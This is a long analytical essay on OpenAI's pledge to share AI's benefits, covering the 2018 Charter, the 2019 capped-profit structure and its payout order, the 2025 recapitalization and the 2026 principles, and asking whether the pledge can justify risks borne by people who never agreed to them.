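# OpenAI's Profit Cap and Charter Promise: How Much Weight a Pledge to Share AI's Benefits Can Bear

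## Background: OpenAI, its promise and the question it raises

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. The company says it serves 1.2 billion users a week, nearly 100 million of whom pay (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*). It started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and ever since it has promised, in one form or another, that the gains from its work will go to humanity. In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI committed to distributing the benefits of advanced AI broadly. A year later it introduced a profit cap, which limited what each investor and employee could earn from its new business arm and assigned everything above the cap to the nonprofit. It later let the caps rise, and in October 2025 it replaced them with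 ordinary shares, of which the nonprofit received about 26 percent.

Two organisations now share the OpenAI name. OpenAI Group PBC is the business, which trains the models, sells the subscriptions and raises the money. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls it. The Foundation is the same legal entity that the founders set up in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., and it took its present name on October 28, 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that on that date the Foundation held 26 percent of the business, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation's control does not depend on its stake, because special voting rights allow it to appoint every director of the business and to replace them at any time.

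### A laboratory without shareholders

The founders announced OpenAI on December 11, 2015. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX. Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine learning researcher, directed the research, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. OpenAI (2015) wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading laboratory able to put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest. The founders chose to do without shareholders because they thought researchers with no investors to repay would find that easier. The laboratory would encourage its staff to publish, would share any patents with the world and would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Four years later, Kahn (2019)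 called the founding "a valiant stand" in an article about how the laboratory had come to take Microsoft's money.

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It may charge for its work and run a surplus, but it must spend that surplus on its stated purpose rather than pay it out as profit. A nonprofit hospital with a surplus, for example, can build a new ward but cannot pay its trustees a dividend. OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which fix its legal purpose, accordingly exclude "the private gain of any person".

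Gifts to such a body also create what lawyers call a charitable trust, the legal duty to use assets given for a charitable purpose only for that purpose. If donors give a museum money to buy paintings, its directors cannot spend it on a hotel, however profitable. In the United States, state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing this duty, which for OpenAI means those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it works. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, opponents of a later restructuring plan reminded both offices that they had the power to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose on behalf of its beneficiaries. Taken literally, OpenAI's mission makes all of humanity its beneficiaries, so it is unusually hard to say what they are owed.

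OpenAI's mission got its present wording in the Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered as new on April 10, 2018. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that could do the jobs of most accountants, programmers and lawyers better than they do, with little supervision, would be well on the way to qualifying, but a program that only plays chess would not. The definition depends on performance at paid work, not on whether the system is conscious or safe. OpenAI still used this definition when it set out its restructuring plan at the end of 2024, but by 2026 Altman had published new principles that, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted,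 focus more on the present.

### Why donations were not enough

OpenAI's founders first thought AI progress would depend more on the ideas of very good researchers than on large clusters of computers, according to the organization's history of its own structure (OpenAI, 2024). Backers had committed $1 billion in 2015, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. They turned out to be wrong about the computers. The most capable systems kept using more computing power, or "compute", which is very expensive at that scale.

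Donors had by then given much less than the original $1 billion. OpenAI puts its cash donations at $137 million, about a seventh of that sum. Musk gave less than a third of the cash. Amazon added $1.8 million in computing credits and discounts, and Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses each added at least $50 million. The total was roughly $240 million. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion, about forty times as much.

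These figures come from an OpenAI post that argued for another change of structure, so the company had a motive to stress how much money it needed. But it gave the same explanation at the time. On March 11, 2019, when it had around 100 employees, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff in the coming years, and that it had decided to grow much faster than it had first planned.

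A nonprofit can accept gifts and borrow money, but it has no shares to sell. Investors who put large sums into a risky young company usually want an equity stake, which is a share of its ownership. The stake entitles them to the same share of whatever the company pays out or sells for, after its debts are settled. Someone who owns 10 percent of a debt-free company that sells for $50 million receives $5 million. Skilled recruits often expect a stake too, because their shares may become worth more than their salaries, and OpenAI was competing for these recruits with some of the richest companies in the world.

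OpenAI adopted a hybrid structure by creating a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the control of the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could hold a claim to profits up to a negotiated cap, and any surplus would belong to the nonprofit. The first round of investment brought in over $100 million from investors including Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July and became the company's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) described the purpose of that deal as building AGI "with widely distributed economic benefits".

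OpenAI LP also had a legal safeguard in the form of a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act for someone else's benefit, or for a set purpose, instead of one's own. A guardian who manages a child's inheritance, for instance, may not lend it to herself on easy terms. Directors of an ordinary company owe such a duty to the company and its shareholders, but OpenAI LP's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the Charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this obligation came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. Much of the later argument was about this obligation. Lawfare reported that when OpenAI proposed to reorganise again, a group of AI experts and legal scholars warned the two attorneys general that its key decision-makers would no longer have a primary duty to the charitable mission.

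### From the capped company to the stock market

By the end of 2024 OpenAI was saying publicly that its hybrid structure no longer suited the sums involved. It wrote that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", and it proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit, the interests of the people its conduct affects and the interests of its shareholders. A clothing maker organised this way, as Patagonia is, may accept a lower profit to pay for a cleaner dye works. Unlike the 2019 duty, this structure does not require directors to put the public benefit first.

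Under the plan of December 2024, the PBC would have run and controlled the business, leaving the nonprofit with shares and a programme of charitable work in health care, education and science. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general and civic leaders, OpenAI dropped part of this plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control (OpenAI, 2025). The exchange of capped claims for ordinary shares went ahead in the recapitalization of October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), put the Foundation's resulting equity at about $130 billion. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's slightly larger stake at around $135 billion. Either figure implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

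The main events, in order:

- December 11, 2015: Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- April 2018: OpenAI published its Charter.
- March 11, 2019: OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, OpenAI LP.
- July 22, 2019: Microsoft invested $1 billion.
- January 23, 2023: Microsoft announced a further investment, which it described only as multibillion-dollar.
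- November 2023: The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive; he was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.
- December 27, 2024: OpenAI proposed a PBC that would run the business itself, with the nonprofit as a shareholder.
- May 5, 2025: OpenAI revised the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control.
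- October 28, 2025: OpenAI completed the recapitalization, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.
- May 2026: A federal jury found that Musk had filed his lawsuit against OpenAI too late, and the judge dismissed the case.
- June 8, 2026: OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential papers for a stock market listing.

*OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) recounts that Musk had sued to remove Altman from the leadership and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. His defeat removed one obstacle to a listing, which would let the general public buy OpenAI's shares for the first time. A confidential filing is an early step that lets the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, review a company's papers before investors see them. OpenAI, by then worth $852 billion, said it had not settled on a date and that some of its plans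 were probably easier to carry out as a private company.

It has not listed since. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman ruled out a listing that year and told *Fortune* it would be an ill-advised moment to go public, "given everything happening with safety". On December 2 Kitson, relaying the *Financial Times*, gave the expected date as the first half of 2027 and put much more emphasis on money. According to that report, OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a month and investors doubted its price. It had cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The two explanations could both be true, and it is hard to tell from outside which mattered more.

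### The question

OpenAI has said from the beginning that the technology it is trying to build could do great harm. In 2015 it wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly". In 2019, in the same post that introduced the profit cap, it warned that machines might pursue goals their operators had specified badly, malicious people might subvert working systems, or the economy might grow out of control without improving human lives. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Such dangers extend beyond a company's customers and shareholders to people who have never opened ChatGPT and whose agreement nobody sought. These people, called "the exposed" here,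 bear the risk now, while OpenAI and its competitors train and release their models. The gains that OpenAI says everyone will share come mostly later, and only if things go well.

That gap in time is why the promise deserves a close look. In 2025 Altman told his employees that he thought "the good will outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude". Even if he is right, a large total doesn't settle who gets it, and people who carry part of the risk may fairly ask what part of the good will come to them. OpenAI's answer is its pledge to share. But if the terms change before the gains arrive, those people cannot take back the risk they have already run. It therefore matters a great deal what exactly OpenAI promised, whether it can change the terms on its own, and whether anyone outside the company can make it deliver. The question is how much such a promise can count toward justifying a risk to people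 who never agreed to it.

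## What the 2018 Charter promised

OpenAI's Charter is about 400 words long and has four headings. The first, "Broadly distributed benefits", has 75 words of text in three sentences. Those sentences make four commitments, about the uses of AGI, the concentration of power, the people OpenAI serves and conflicts of interest. Some of these are much easier to check than others.

### The sharing promise, clause by clause

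In the Charter's first commitment, OpenAI promised to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for "the benefit of all". In 2018 "we" meant the nonprofit, the only OpenAI that existed. OpenAI owes this commitment to everyone, but it is less clear what it owes them. The sentence is about how people use AGI and doesn't mention the money AGI earns. Suppose OpenAI sold hospitals an excellent diagnostic system at a very high price. If patients lived longer, OpenAI could fairly claim to have kept this commitment, even if all the profit went to shareholders.

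The Charter's promise does not apply until AGI exists and OpenAI has some say over its deployment. OpenAI defined AGI in the Charter but did not specify who would decide that it had arrived, and this may soon matter. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Altman said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Others may disagree with him, and the Charter has no procedure for settling the dispute.

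OpenAI would clearly breach the Charter if it reserved AGI for one government or a few rich clients without a safety reason. Most cases would be harder to judge, because "the benefit of all" can mean a benefit to every person or to humanity on balance. If a translator loses her living to a cheap AI service that benefits billions of other people, OpenAI has broken its promise under the first reading but not the second. The difference matters a great deal to people who could lose their work to AI, since a gain for humanity on balance may leave any one of them with nothing.

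The commitment on power already applies, because it covers "AI or AGI". OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", and its meaning depends largely on "unduly". Any useful tool gives its buyer a little more power, and OpenAI didn't say how much is too much. Knowingly helping a general plan a coup would clearly break the promise, but real cases are harder to judge. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reports that Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for the military. OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. A defender of the deal can argue that equipping an elected government's armed forces doesn't concentrate power unduly. A critic can answer that military power is exactly what the clause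 was meant to cover. They disagree about what "unduly" means, and the Charter doesn't define it.

"Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" sounds the most like law. A fiduciary duty is usually worth having because the person it protects can go to court. Humanity can't sue, so in Delaware the attorney general acts for it, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) names "all of humanity" as the beneficiaries she represents. The duty applies at all times, and OpenAI would breach it by putting somebody else's interest ahead of humanity's. But humanity's interests often conflict. Releasing a powerful biology model early might speed up the search for new medicines and also help someone make a weapon, so OpenAI could defend either releasing the model or holding it back as loyal to humanity.

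Other AI companies make similar promises, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on this sentence. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares it with the mission statements of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which also promise to benefit humanity. Google's parent is a traditional for-profit corporation, while Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque, a law professor, concludes that all three companies end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest. Even if that sweeping conclusion is only partly right, the language alone can't be much of a restraint if an ordinary corporation can adopt nearly the same wording.

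The promise on conflicts of interest is the easiest of the four to check, because the evidence is in shareholdings and contracts. OpenAI promised to "always diligently act to minimize" conflicts among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. In 2019 it turned part of this promise into rules. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the new company at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

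*OpenAI Report Card*, a watchdog page from October 2026, lists OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held personal equity. It also lists Altman's stake of roughly $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company from which OpenAI was negotiating to buy power. These are conflicts of interest in any ordinary sense. It is less certain that they breach the Charter, because OpenAI promised to minimize conflicts, which it could do by keeping the people concerned out of the decision. The 2019 voting rule would not have covered them, since it dealt with stakes in OpenAI itself and not in its suppliers.

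### What OpenAI left out

In the Charter, OpenAI did not specify what share of its gains it would distribute, or when or how it would pay. It named no recipient more specific than humanity and set no rule for amending the text. The promise resembles a will in which a woman writes that her wealth should benefit her town. Her heirs can honour that wish in almost any way they like. If she had instead left a tenth of her estate to the town library, payable within a year of her death, the library could sue for the money.

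OpenAI had a decent excuse for most of these gaps. In 2018 it had no product or commercial revenue, and it wrote in the Charter that the timeline to AGI "remains uncertain", so any percentage would have been a guess about a business that did not exist. But that doesn't excuse the missing amendment rule, because OpenAI could have specified who could change the Charter, how much notice they had to give and whether anyone outside had to agree without knowing anything about future profits.

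The Charter is more exact under "Long-term safety". OpenAI wrote there that it feared a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

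This "stop-and-assist" promise has most of the details that the sharing promise lacks. OpenAI must take a particular action for a particular kind of recipient once a rival's chances pass a rough threshold. If a panel of good forecasters in 2027 gave Anthropic a 60 percent chance of building AGI by 2029, and gave OpenAI much lower odds, anybody could ask why OpenAI was still training rival models. In 2019 OpenAI even accepted a financial cost for the promise, writing that it would merge with a value-aligned organization even if this meant "reduced or zero payouts to investors".

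The promise still has large gaps. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to building AGI, and it wrote only that the trigger "might be" the one it named. Not For Private Gain observed in September 2026 that OpenAI had given little public indication of its current view of the commitment, and asked it to explain what it had done to prepare. Still, one can say what keeping this promise would look like, which is much harder to do for the sharing promise.

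### A duty to publish and a duty to perform

Publishing the Charter on a website does not by itself make it binding. The articles of incorporation do bind the nonprofit, but the purpose that Not For Private Gain quotes from them includes only the mission, not the Charter's more detailed commitments.

The Charter gained more force in 2019, when OpenAI bound its new company to put the Charter's aims ahead of investors' returns. The company's operating agreement, the contract governing how it was run, later included a similar rule. Not For Private Gain quotes the rule, under which the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". A manager could cite it to justify turning down a lucrative customer because the deal would concentrate power, and an investor who complained would already have agreed to it.

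So the contract protected OpenAI's managers against its investors, but it did much less for the public, who had not signed it and could not use it to object if the same manager took the deal. OpenAI also left itself some flexibility, declaring itself committed "legally and personally" to the mission but warning in the same passage that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

It did so in October 2025, when the recapitalization replaced the old company with the PBC. The PBC's own founding document, a certificate of incorporation, includes the mission but not the stop-and-assist promise. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concludes that the promise would have to be in the certificate to bind the PBC legally. The same reasoning applies to the Charter's words on sharing.

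The Charter survived elsewhere, in a memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the nonprofit before the deal closed. Under the memorandum's fourth paragraph, the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

A duty to publish a text does not include a duty to do what it describes. If a city requires landlords to post a repair policy in the lobby, a landlord whose roof leaks all winter complies as long as the notice is on the wall. If the policy is also in the tenants' leases, they can make him fix the roof. When Not For Private Gain went through the agreement point by point in September 2026, it rated OpenAI compliant with the fourth paragraph because the Charter was still on the company's website. That rating seems correct under the paragraph's wording, but OpenAI could have earned it without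 sharing anything.

The phrase "will use" can also be read more strongly, as an undertaking of its own. Delaware's version is more direct, since one of the commitments its attorney general announced has the PBC "using the principles" in the Charter to execute the mission. Not For Private Gain takes this to mean that the PBC has adopted the Charter afresh, and it quotes a lawyer in the Delaware office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". State officials presumably would not have negotiated hard for the Charter unless they expected it to have some effect.

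Even so, the stronger reading would give the sharing promise only limited help. A judge can order a company to use a principle only if she knows what would count as failing to use it. She could assess stop-and-assist by looking at the rival's progress and whether OpenAI had stopped competing, but "the benefit of all" specifies no sum, date or recipient, so she might well conclude that OpenAI's directors were entitled to their own view of what it required.

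It is also unclear how easily OpenAI could change the Charter. The memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address and does not reproduce the text. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval for six kinds of change, including amendments to the article that states its mission, but changing the Charter is not one of them. If OpenAI rewrote the sharing promise, the attorneys general might object, but they would have to argue from the agreement's general purpose.

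### The mission in the tax returns

OpenAI has also described its mission in its tax returns, where the wording has changed a good deal. American charities must state their mission each year on a return called Form 990. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, notes that this statement has legal weight because the tax authorities can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, lists OpenAI's statements from 2016 to 2024.

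In the first of these returns, OpenAI wrote that it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" and that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. It had dropped the aim of sharing openly by the 2018 return, but the words about distribution were still in the return for 2023. In that return, OpenAI's *Form 990* (2024), the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman signed the next one, OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), on November 17, 2025, twenty days after the recapitalization. Its one-sentence mission statement is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

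Most of the attention went to the loss of "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the change and, in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, takes it as a signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. He argues that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for a goal that appears in neither organization's mission. The loss of "widely and evenly" matters more for the pledge to share. "Evenly" set a real, if loose, standard. If one percent of the world's people received ninety percent of the gains, nobody could call that even, but a lawyer could still argue that AGI had benefited all of humanity. The Charter does not use the word, so once OpenAI dropped it from the tax return, it no longer appeared in any of the organization's main statements of purpose.

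However, I would be careful about reading a motive into this. OpenAI had already used the short sentence from 2025 to state its mission in the 2018 Charter, and it matches the articles of incorporation.

OpenAI has explained its changing language by saying that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". Gioino quotes this in her account of the missing word, but OpenAI published it in December 2024, almost eleven months before Altman signed the return in question, to explain how it had rephrased its mission in 2019. The statement shows OpenAI's general attitude but is not a reply to Ebrahim. It is also a rather weak defence of the pledge, because a goal as broad as benefiting humanity can stay the same while the division of the gains changes completely. For example, a company that used to give the public most of its profits and now gives it a tenth can truthfully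 say that it still aims to benefit humanity.

### The principles and the plan of 2026

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Universal prosperity is the closest to the old promise of broad benefit. Altman wants "a future where everyone can have an excellent life", and he expects to get there mainly through access. OpenAI and others would build a great deal of computing infrastructure, making AI cheap, and people everywhere would use it to create new wealth. He adds that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can take part.

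The press soon noticed the change of tone. A *Business Insider* comparison, reposted by index.vn as *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, objected that "commitments got vaguer" and that OpenAI, which had set goals for itself in 2018, was now offering suggestions to everybody else. Desmarais also complained about vague calls on society, and pointed out that the promise to step aside for a safer rival was missing.

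This criticism is largely right about the sharing of wealth. OpenAI wrote "we commit" three times in the Charter, while Altman does not use the phrase. Only governments now have anything specific to do about dividing the gains. That is partly reasonable, since a serious plan to spread the wealth from AI would surely require rewriting the tax system, which a single company can't do. But it also means that if the gains never reach most people, OpenAI can say that governments didn't act.

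Other parts of the criticism go too far. Altman still makes promises that begin with "we will", including one to resist the consolidation of power and one to make significant use of the Foundation's resources against new risks. His sentence about trading "some empowerment for more resilience" describes a trade between access and safety, since he uses resilience to mean protection against dangers such as engineered pathogens and cyberattacks. *Business Insider* saw in it a hint that OpenAI would put competitiveness ahead of access for everyone. Altman also expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This is the closest the new text comes to stop-and-assist, though it has no trigger and does not commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

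The 2026 text is more complete than the Charter in one respect, because it includes a sort of amendment rule. Under "adaptability", Altman promises that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". This entitles the public to an explanation of changes but not to be consulted before they are made.

It is unclear how the two documents fit together. OpenAI left the Charter in place, and under the 2025 agreements the PBC is still supposed to use the Charter's principles. But in its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "five core principles" guide its work, and those were Altman's. Altman's principles omit the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival, so an employee could not tell from the two documents whether OpenAI still intends to keep it.

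OpenAI published *Built for broad benefit*, a plan by Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, five days after the policy agenda, on the day it disclosed its confidential filing for a stock market listing. Altman and Pachocki (2026) describe building AI in service of humanity as their "first commitment" and set three goals for OpenAI: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up economic growth "while working to ensure the gains are widely shared", and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI.

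The personal AGI is the most definite offer to the public in any of these texts, because it is a specific thing for everyone on Earth. But it has no date, and Altman and Pachocki do not say whether people would have to pay for it. They are vaguer about money, writing that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity AI creates. An opportunity does not guarantee a share, and they do not say how large the share would be or how it would be paid out.

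OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, written while the profit cap was still in force, described the limit on shareholders' returns partly "as a way to share the benefits with society". The principles and the plan of 2026 contain no comparable mechanism.

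## How the profit cap was meant to share the gains

The profit cap specified who would receive money and how to calculate the amount, which the Charter had not done. The nonprofit would get whatever remained after investors and employees had received the most their contracts allowed. If OpenAI earned enough, the contracts would require it to pay the nonprofit a large sum, whether or not anyone still wanted to share the gains. But the earnings required were very high, and OpenAI kept a good deal of control over when it would pay anyone.

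### Why OpenAI chose a cap

OpenAI gave two reasons for the design in March 2019. It needed capital, and it wanted most of what it created to benefit everyone.

OpenAI needed more capital than gifts could provide. According to its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the language model GPT-3 took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. Donors also had no claim on later profits. In its defence against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) recounted that when Altman sent Musk a draft of the 2019 announcement, Musk asked him to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the new company.

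An ordinary company could also have raised the capital, but OpenAI wrote that it wanted "most of the value (monetary or otherwise)" to benefit everyone, and called the cap an important first step. Brockman and Sutskever, who signed the post, expected a successful OpenAI to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. That implies at least a hundred times as much, so if OpenAI owed them $10 billion, it would have to create at least $1 trillion in value. A few months later, Kahn reported that OpenAI considered AGI certain to be worth many times the cap.

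The cap could divide only the money that OpenAI earned and chose to distribute, not all the value it created. If a free chatbot helps a farmer save her crop, she keeps the gain and OpenAI has nothing to pay out. Because of the words "or otherwise", OpenAI could also count the farmer's crop toward its goal, which made the goal easier to reach and harder to measure.

### How the money was to move

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a business in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners contribute without managing. The nonprofit was the general partner. The limited partners were the investors, who put in money, and the employees, who received something similar to shares in a start-up.

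Each limited partner agreed on a cap with OpenAI in advance. When OpenAI distributed profits, the partner would take its share until its total reached the cap, and then its claim would end. Later contracts used the term "target redemption amount" for that total. The rule for a single holder is:

payout = min(uncapped share, multiple × investment)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two amounts, and the uncapped share is what the holder would receive if there were no limit.

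Suppose an investor puts in $10 million, with her return capped at 100 times that, or $1 billion, and is entitled to 1 percent of everything OpenAI pays out. If OpenAI pays out $20 billion in total, she gets $200 million, twenty times her investment, and the cap has no effect. At $100 billion, she reaches the cap. At $150 billion, an ordinary shareholder with 1 percent would get $1.5 billion, but she still gets $1 billion, and the other $500 million goes to somebody else. TechCrunch used the same $10 million example on the day of the announcement to show how high the cap was.

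Who gets the $500 million depends on the order of payment. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that any excess returns would go to the nonprofit, and a reader could easily take this to mean that the nonprofit would start collecting an investor's share as soon as that investor reached their cap. The 2023 terms were less favourable to the nonprofit, which would receive the remainder only after OpenAI had paid every holder's target redemption amount. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained these terms when he testified for Musk at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

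The difference is in when the nonprofit gets paid. Suppose two investors split all payouts equally, one with a cap of $1 billion and the other with a cap of $4 billion. After OpenAI has paid out $2 billion, each has $1 billion and the first investor has reached the cap. If the nonprofit takes over the first investor's half straight away, it has $1.5 billion by the time total payouts reach $5 billion. If the other investor instead takes everything until she has her $4 billion, the nonprofit has nothing at that point. By $8 billion, it has $3 billion under either rule. Waiting therefore costs the nonprofit nothing in the end if OpenAI succeeds on a huge scale, but the nonprofit could lose its whole share if the profits stop early.

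The fullest account of who came before whom also dates from 2023, when Microsoft was negotiating its largest investment. Fortune (2023) saw documents for the deal, and in a separate article Fortune (2023) relayed further figures from the news site Semafor, with a warning that the terms could still change. Together with Schizer's testimony, they give this order:

1. The "first close partners" would get their original money back. *Fortune* could not tell whether these were the investors of 2019 or a later group.
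2. Microsoft would take 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its own investment.
3. Microsoft would then have a 49 percent stake, other investors another 49 percent and the nonprofit 2 percent.
4. Once every holder had reached its cap, the nonprofit would take everything that followed.

In an ordinary company, lenders get a fixed amount and shareholders own whatever is left. OpenAI's investors were more like lenders because their returns were capped, although the cap was very high and they had no right to insist on payment. The nonprofit took the shareholders' usual place, so it had the most to gain if OpenAI was spectacularly successful but the least if its success was moderate.

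### Who had a cap of 100 times

The cap of 100 times applied only to the first round of investors. In the post announcing it, OpenAI wrote that it would negotiate caps partner by partner and expected lower multiples in later rounds. Many descriptions of OpenAI still treat 100 times as the cap for everybody. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, for instance, gives it as the limit for both investors and employees.

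Microsoft's investment was the first big test of the profit cap. Kahn learned in July 2019 that OpenAI did not count Microsoft's $1 billion as part of the first round and would not disclose Microsoft's cap. During the crisis over Altman's dismissal, Fortune (2023) described a sliding scale on which the earliest investors could earn up to 100 times their investment and later ones less. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) draws on planning documents from early 2023. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by then, so the $92 billion target was roughly seven times its investment.

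An investor with a lower multiple could still have a larger claim. The first round brought in a little over $100 million, so at 100 times its investors could take somewhat more than $10 billion between them. Microsoft, at seven times, could take far more on its much larger investment. How long the nonprofit had to wait depended on the sum of all these claims. OpenAI's phrase "capped-profit company" obscures this somewhat, because nothing limited the company's profits or the total that investors as a group could receive.

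Employees could also lose their claims long before reaching any cap. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governed a holding company whose members included OpenAI staff. By default, a quarter of a member's interest vested after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three. A member who left early lost the unvested part. One who didn't sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days of leaving lost all her units, including vested ones. Nobody could transfer an interest without the company's consent. The unvested profits that a departing member gave up went to other members' accounts.

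### The nonprofit's two claims

Besides the residual, the nonprofit had a capped stake of its own. OpenAI told California's attorney general that the nonprofit received this stake in exchange for assets it transferred to the new company in 2019. The stake represented the fair market value of the assets, based on an independent valuation that the nonprofit's board had requested. According to figures Schizer gave at trial, the nonprofit had contributed intellectual property worth $60.8 million, and its target redemption amount was $6.08 billion. That was 100 times its contribution, the same multiple the first investors had.

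The arrangement is like a landowner contributing a field to a housing development. The builders treat the field as an investment and pay her alongside the other investors, each up to an agreed maximum. She also keeps whatever money is left after everyone has received their maximum. She earns something from the field if the houses sell reasonably well, but if they sell for extremely high prices, the leftover money is worth much more than the field.

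OpenAI's nonprofit could receive up to $6.08 billion from its capped stake, which could pay something even if OpenAI did only moderately well. The residual had no upper limit but might be worth nothing. The 2 percent in the reported payment order is probably the capped stake, since $6.08 billion was about 2.2 percent of the $275 billion OpenAI then needed to pay every holder in full.

Schizer questioned this share, asking whether Microsoft's contribution was really fifteen times as important as the nonprofit's, since its target was about fifteen times as large. His comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Microsoft had put in more than 200 times as much by value. Its target was about seven times its contribution, while the nonprofit's was a hundred times. The comparison also covers only the capped stake, and nearly all of the nonprofit's share would come from the residual if AGI earned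 as much as OpenAI expected.

A more useful question is whether $60.8 million was the right price. Each extra dollar in the valuation would have added $100 to the nonprofit's cap, so an error of $1 million would have changed the cap by $100 million. The figure is less than half of what donors had given, but research can easily be worth less than it cost, and in 2019 OpenAI had no product to show what its ideas would earn. An independent valuation is a reasonable protection, but the nonprofit still had to set a price for its research before anyone knew whether it would make money.

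### Was 100 times too high?

On the day the structure was announced, TechCrunch reported concern that it was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have achieved many of the same goals. It compared OpenAI's reasoning to an offer of great terms on Martian real estate. Anyone who doubted that profits would ever exceed 100 times the investment would see little sacrifice in giving away the excess.

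The multiple determined how well OpenAI had to do before any of an investor's returns went to the public. An investor who put in $10 million could have collected up to $100 million with a multiple of 10, or $1 billion with a multiple of 100. Very few investments in young companies return 100 times the money, so in nearly every ordinary success, OpenAI's first investors would have earned as much as they would have without a cap.

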